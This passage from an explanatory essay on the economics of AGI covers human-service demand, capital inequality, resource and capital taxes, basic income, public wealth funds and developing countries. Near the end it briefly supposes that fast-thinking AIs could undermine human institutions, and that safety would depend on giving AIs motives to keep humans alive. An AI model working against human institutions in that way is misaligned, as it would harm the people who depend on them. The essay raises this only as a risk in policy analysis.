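Natural resources could become a much tighter constraint, though. The formula keeps land's share constant however scarce land gets. If AIs multiplied and producers could not find ways to use less land or energy, resource owners' share would rise and wages would fall faster than the formula implies. Trammell lists natural resources among the things that could come to dominate the economy, and he thinks it possible that wages will fall to zero.

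### Work that people want done by people

Tabarrok also argues that people own the AIs and will spend some of their gains on things other people make. When farming was mechanized, people spent most of the extra income on goods and services that horses could not provide. The owners of AI, however, might prefer a human waiter or a handmade chair.

Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, calls this the relational sector in *What will be scarce?*, meaning work in which human involvement is part of what the customer buys. Imas includes teaching, nursing, therapy and hospitality as well as art. A doctor might leave the diagnosis and paperwork to AI but still deliver the news. On this view, horses were different because customers only wanted a load moved and didn't mind when a truck did it instead.

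Imas expects this sector to grow because people change what they buy as they get richer. About 40% of American workers were in farming in 1900, and fewer than 2% are now, because people spent the savings from cheaper food on other things. He cites an estimate that rising incomes explain more than three quarters of such shifts between sectors, and changes in relative prices explain the rest. In an experiment he ran with Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. Making a print one of a kind raised its value by 44% if a human had made it and by 21% if AI had.

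What holds for art prints may not hold for jobs like nursing, and Imas said in a 2026 interview with Patel that economists lack data on how much extra people would pay to keep a human in most jobs. He claims only that labor's share of income will not shrink to zero, not that it will hold up. He also thinks the argument works best for rich countries and worries about poorer ones that depend on making standard goods for export.

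Forethought published Trammell's main objections to relying on this demand. One is that human services take up the customer's time. If AI entertainment is good enough, people may turn down a free ticket to a human concert to spend the evening on something else. Another is that AI will keep inventing new things to buy. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that once everyone had enough horses, cheese and yurts, they would spend nearly all their money on singers. But people went on to invent cars and smartphones, and singers still receive a tiny share of spending.

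Albrecht replies that even a small remaining market could support a lot of work. Suppose 85% of spending goes to products with no human labor in them, and 30% of the remaining 15% pays for labor. Labor's share of income would be 4.5%, compared with about 60% now. If the economy grew more than 13-fold, that smaller share would be worth more than today's total wages. These percentages are assumptions, and a few famous performers might collect most of the wages while everyone else competed with AI.

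Shulman questions this demand with the example of a robot nanny. He told 80,000 Hours that it could look after a child day and night, draw on experience with millions of other children and provide expert medical care in an emergency. Parents who insisted on a human nanny would have to pay for one, and if incomes are roughly equal, an hour of the nanny's work would cost about what a parent earns in an hour. The parents would in effect be looking after a stranger's child all day to get worse care for their own. He also said that billionaires could take turns serving one another dinner, but they do not spend their fortunes that way.

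This argument is about how much people would work, and it does not imply that the few who did would earn too little to eat. If everyone were rich, a human nanny could demand high pay. The argument also depends on incomes being roughly equal. A billionaire can hire a waiter for a year with a few hours' investment income, and if most of the gains from AI went to a small group, its members could afford plenty of human service. Staff with nothing else to live on would have much less power to refuse a low wage.

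## Living on capital income and redistribution

Retired people often live comfortably without earning wages. If AI pushed wages below subsistence, everyone else could do the same, provided they had income from something other than work. This could be capital income, meaning dividends, interest and rent from things they own, or money the government raises by taxing owners. When machines do nearly all the work, nearly all income goes to whoever owns the machines and the resources they use, so people who own little depend on the government.

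### Who owns what

About 25% of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, according to *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a 2025 essay by Trammell and Patel. In 2022, 42% held no stocks. The essay uses the Gini coefficient to measure inequality, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for US incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded stocks. The highest on record for any country's income is South Africa's 0.63 in 2014. If all income came from capital and every dollar of wealth earned the same return, American incomes would become as unequal as American wealth and exceed that record.

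People with little wealth also tend to hold it in assets that may lose value. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that many old capital goods could become worth less relative to natural resources. If robots can build a warehouse for a tenth of today's cost, nobody will pay the old price for an existing one. Land doesn't face this competition because robots cannot make more of it.

Real estate, mostly their own homes, makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans. Most of a home's value comes from the building and from being near other people, rather than from the land itself. Trammell points out that the price of a median US house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. He expects buildings and closeness to other people to matter less in an automated economy, and company shares to do better. But small savers usually cannot invest in private firms, which now hold 19% of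 US corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000.

Even modest savings might be enough to live on if returns were very high. Living at the World Bank's $3-a-day poverty line takes $1,095 a year, which would require $21,900 of capital at a 5% return but only $3,650 at 30%. Trammell told Patel in 2026 that an economy productive enough to automate most work would probably either pay high interest or make most goods rapidly cheaper, so a little saving would protect many people.

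A high return on capital doesn't help someone with no savings to invest. Today that person can save part of a wage, or persuade investors to back a business, because investors need talented people and cannot buy copies of them. With AGI, an investor could fund a hundred companies run by copies of an AI and keep all the profits, so a gifted founder with no money would have nothing to offer. Trammell therefore expects new fortunes to displace old ones less often. The rich also tend to save more and earn higher returns, so the wealth gap would probably widen. Someone who started with nothing might live well on a public payment and still have no way to move up.

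### A small share of a very large economy

Shulman responded to the worry about people without savings by saying that governments already redistribute a good deal. Government spending is about half of national output in some countries. He told 80,000 Hours that if output rose 100-fold or 1,000-fold and governments kept taking the same share, people would on average be hundreds of times richer.

Wiblin suggested that even 1% of world output might let everyone live in luxury. World output was about $110 trillion in 2024. If it grew 100-fold, 1% of it split among 8 billion people would come to $13,750 each per year, or about $38 a day. That is hardly luxury in a rich country, but it is far above subsistence. Without that growth, a 1% share would provide only 38 cents a day, and output would have to grow about eightfold for the share to reach $3 a day.

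The calculation also assumes that food stays affordable even if AI companies outbid farmers for land. Someone who can live on $3 a day now could live on $38 until food and other basics cost more than 12 times as much. The calculation divides the money equally among everyone in the world, which would require governments to send most of it abroad.

Shulman thinks that raising the money will eventually become easier, because governments can charge for natural resources. Suppose a company can earn $100 a year from a plot of land after paying all its other costs. If the government charges $90 a year for the plot, the company still gains by using it, and the charge doesn't reduce the amount of land. But a 90% tax on the profits of a new factory might stop anyone from building it. Shulman argues that once industry has expanded until only natural resources limit it, governments could auction the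 right to use those resources and lose very little production.

Trammell agrees that a resource tax neither slows growth nor drives investment abroad, but he doubts it would raise enough. Natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, and the tax cannot raise more than that because nobody will want a plot that is taxed more than it can earn. He expects that share to approach 100% if solar panels and robot factories fill the world, though that could take a long time. Imas likewise told Patel that a land tax would not pay for the programs under discussion.

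How much is enough depends on the goal and the date. If governments could collect the full 5% and share it worldwide, each person would get $1.88 a day in an economy the size of 2024's, which is below the poverty line. In an economy 100 times larger, each person would get $68,750 a year, enough to end poverty while leaving 95% of income with the owners of everything else. The payment would also partly protect people against rising food prices, because the higher rents behind those prices would increase it too.

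Some countries have far more natural resources per person than others. Shulman put population density at roughly 8,000 people per square kilometer in Singapore and two or three in Canada and Australia. But he pointed out that most of the Earth's resources lie in international waters. He also thinks the planet's ability to shed heat may end up limiting energy use. Governments could then issue permits to release heat and divide them among countries by population, which would spread the revenue more evenly.

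Trammell favors taxing capital itself, at higher rates for bigger fortunes, to limit inequality as well as poverty. The tax would slow growth, and investors could avoid it by building elsewhere. He imagines an investor with equal holdings in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If the investor earns 5% a year and puts all new money into the low-tax country, that country will hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after around a decade. At a 100% return, this takes no more than a year. A capital tax would therefore need international agreement, and a country that stayed out might soon have an economy too large for the others to punish.

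### Governments that no longer need their people

Wiblin objected that governments may lose their reasons to redistribute income. Today they rely on citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the military. He asked why people would keep the political power to vote themselves an income if robots did all of this. He conceded that supporting everyone would be so cheap that even slight concern from those in power might be enough.

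Shulman told 80,000 Hours that redistribution "would not be a close call" in democracies, because voters would have far more to gain from it than from work. He was much more worried about dictatorships. Norway and Alaska share their oil revenue widely, but in some other countries a small elite steals most of it. A ruler with robot police and soldiers would also have fewer practical reasons not to murder and torture people. Much would depend on whom the robots obeyed. Their makers could make them answer to a parliament or the electorate as well as to a president, and that choice might be very hard to reverse.

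He saw emigration as a partial protection. A cruel regime loses little by letting people go, so richer and kinder countries might be able to negotiate their exit. But those countries would have to admit them, and would lose one of their main reasons to accept immigrants once they no longer needed workers.

The argument about voters works only if democracies stay democratic. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, discuss the fear that they won't. Democracy and the welfare state may have flourished after the Industrial Revolution partly because employers needed skilled workers, who could organize and strike. Trammell and Ho think it may be too fatalistic to expect democracy and the welfare state to disappear when that need does. Nearly every developed country makes large payments to disabled and elderly people, whose labor employers do not value highly. This is only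 mildly reassuring, because the workers who pay for pensions expect to draw them one day, and governments still need those workers.

An untaxable endowment, which Shulman suggested in place of a basic income shared with AIs, would be a firmer guarantee. Writing it into law would not be enough, because if AIs think a million times faster than people, they would do a million years' worth of thinking in a single year, and the arrangement could collapse in that time. He suggested building AIs that want humans to survive and will work to keep the institutions stable. The safety of the endowment would then depend on how well the methods for giving AIs those motives work.

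### Cash, shares and public funds

Trammell and Ho compare proposals by how much control they give citizens over capital. A universal basic income gives people cash and leaves the capital with its owners. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns shares and uses the returns for the public. Alaska's fund pays residents a dividend, while Norway's helps pay for public services. Universal basic capital gives each citizen shares of their own. In the most extreme case they imagine, citizens hold switches that could shut down some of the machines, much as workers can now strike. They warn that this could be extremely dangerous.

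Imas told Patel that he worries about relying on a basic income, because people with no work to sell would be at the mercy of whoever was in office. A shareholder at least has property rights. But shares would not produce income quickly enough to help people who lost their jobs within six months, and the government might pick companies that later failed. Imas pointed to a negative income tax as a faster option, since it tops up low incomes and could guarantee a minimum from the day it became law. He expects countries to end up with several of these schemes at once.

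In the same interview, Trammell suggested raising money through a broad tax and using it to buy shares for everyone. He hoped to avoid a populist plan to seize the stock of a few famous companies instead.

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill much like that in June 2026. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his Senate office, describes a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, which would go into a public fund. According to Fortune (2026), the tax would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. Sanders values the fund at $7 trillion and expects a 5% dividend, or $350 billion a year. Split among about 340 million Americans, that is about $1,030 each a year, or $2.82 a day.

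At current valuations, the payment would not lift a person with no other income above the World Bank's extreme poverty line, and living in the United States costs far more. The dividend would have to grow about 15-fold to pay $15,000 a year. The fund would also leave citizens dependent on politicians, since the president would nominate the seven commissioners who vote its shares. Critics told The Center Square that the bill would push AI companies to move abroad. A single levy on existing stock does not make future investment less profitable, but investors might reasonably fear a second levy.

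OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. The fund could invest in companies that use AI as well as those that build it, so its returns would depend less on choosing the companies that succeed. But as The Decoder noted, OpenAI did not specify where the money would come from.

Some of the political pressure that Shulman predicted has already appeared. In one survey, 69% of Americans supported making AI companies hand half their stock to a public fund (Stanciuc 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*). President Trump has also spoken in favor of making the public a partner in AI companies (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). But according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled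 by Sanders*, Sanders's bill was unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress.

### Countries outside the AI industry

An American fund would pay Americans, not people in poor countries. For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because they could import machines and methods that made their underused workers more productive. Trammell expects this catch-up growth to slow or stop once machines can replace those workers. Natural resources would help some countries, but foreigners own much of the developing world's resources, including about half of South Africa's.

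He told Patel that governments of poorer countries should start buying into the AI economy now, either through a sovereign wealth fund or by subsidizing their citizens' purchases of shares, and should keep training workers in case AGI takes a long time to arrive. Imas thought the plan's success would depend on who captured the gains. Electricity mostly enriched the businesses and households that used it, while the profits from social media went to the platforms. If freely available AI models stay only six to nine months behind the best, companies everywhere can benefit, and a broad index fund would give a country such as Nigeria a share. If a few private companies keep the gains, Nigeria may have no easy way to invest in them.

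A country would need $730 billion invested at a 30% annual return, or $4.4 trillion at 5%, to pay 200 million people $3 a day each. The countries with the most people near the poverty line have the least to invest, so they would need money or shares from richer countries unless returns were very high.
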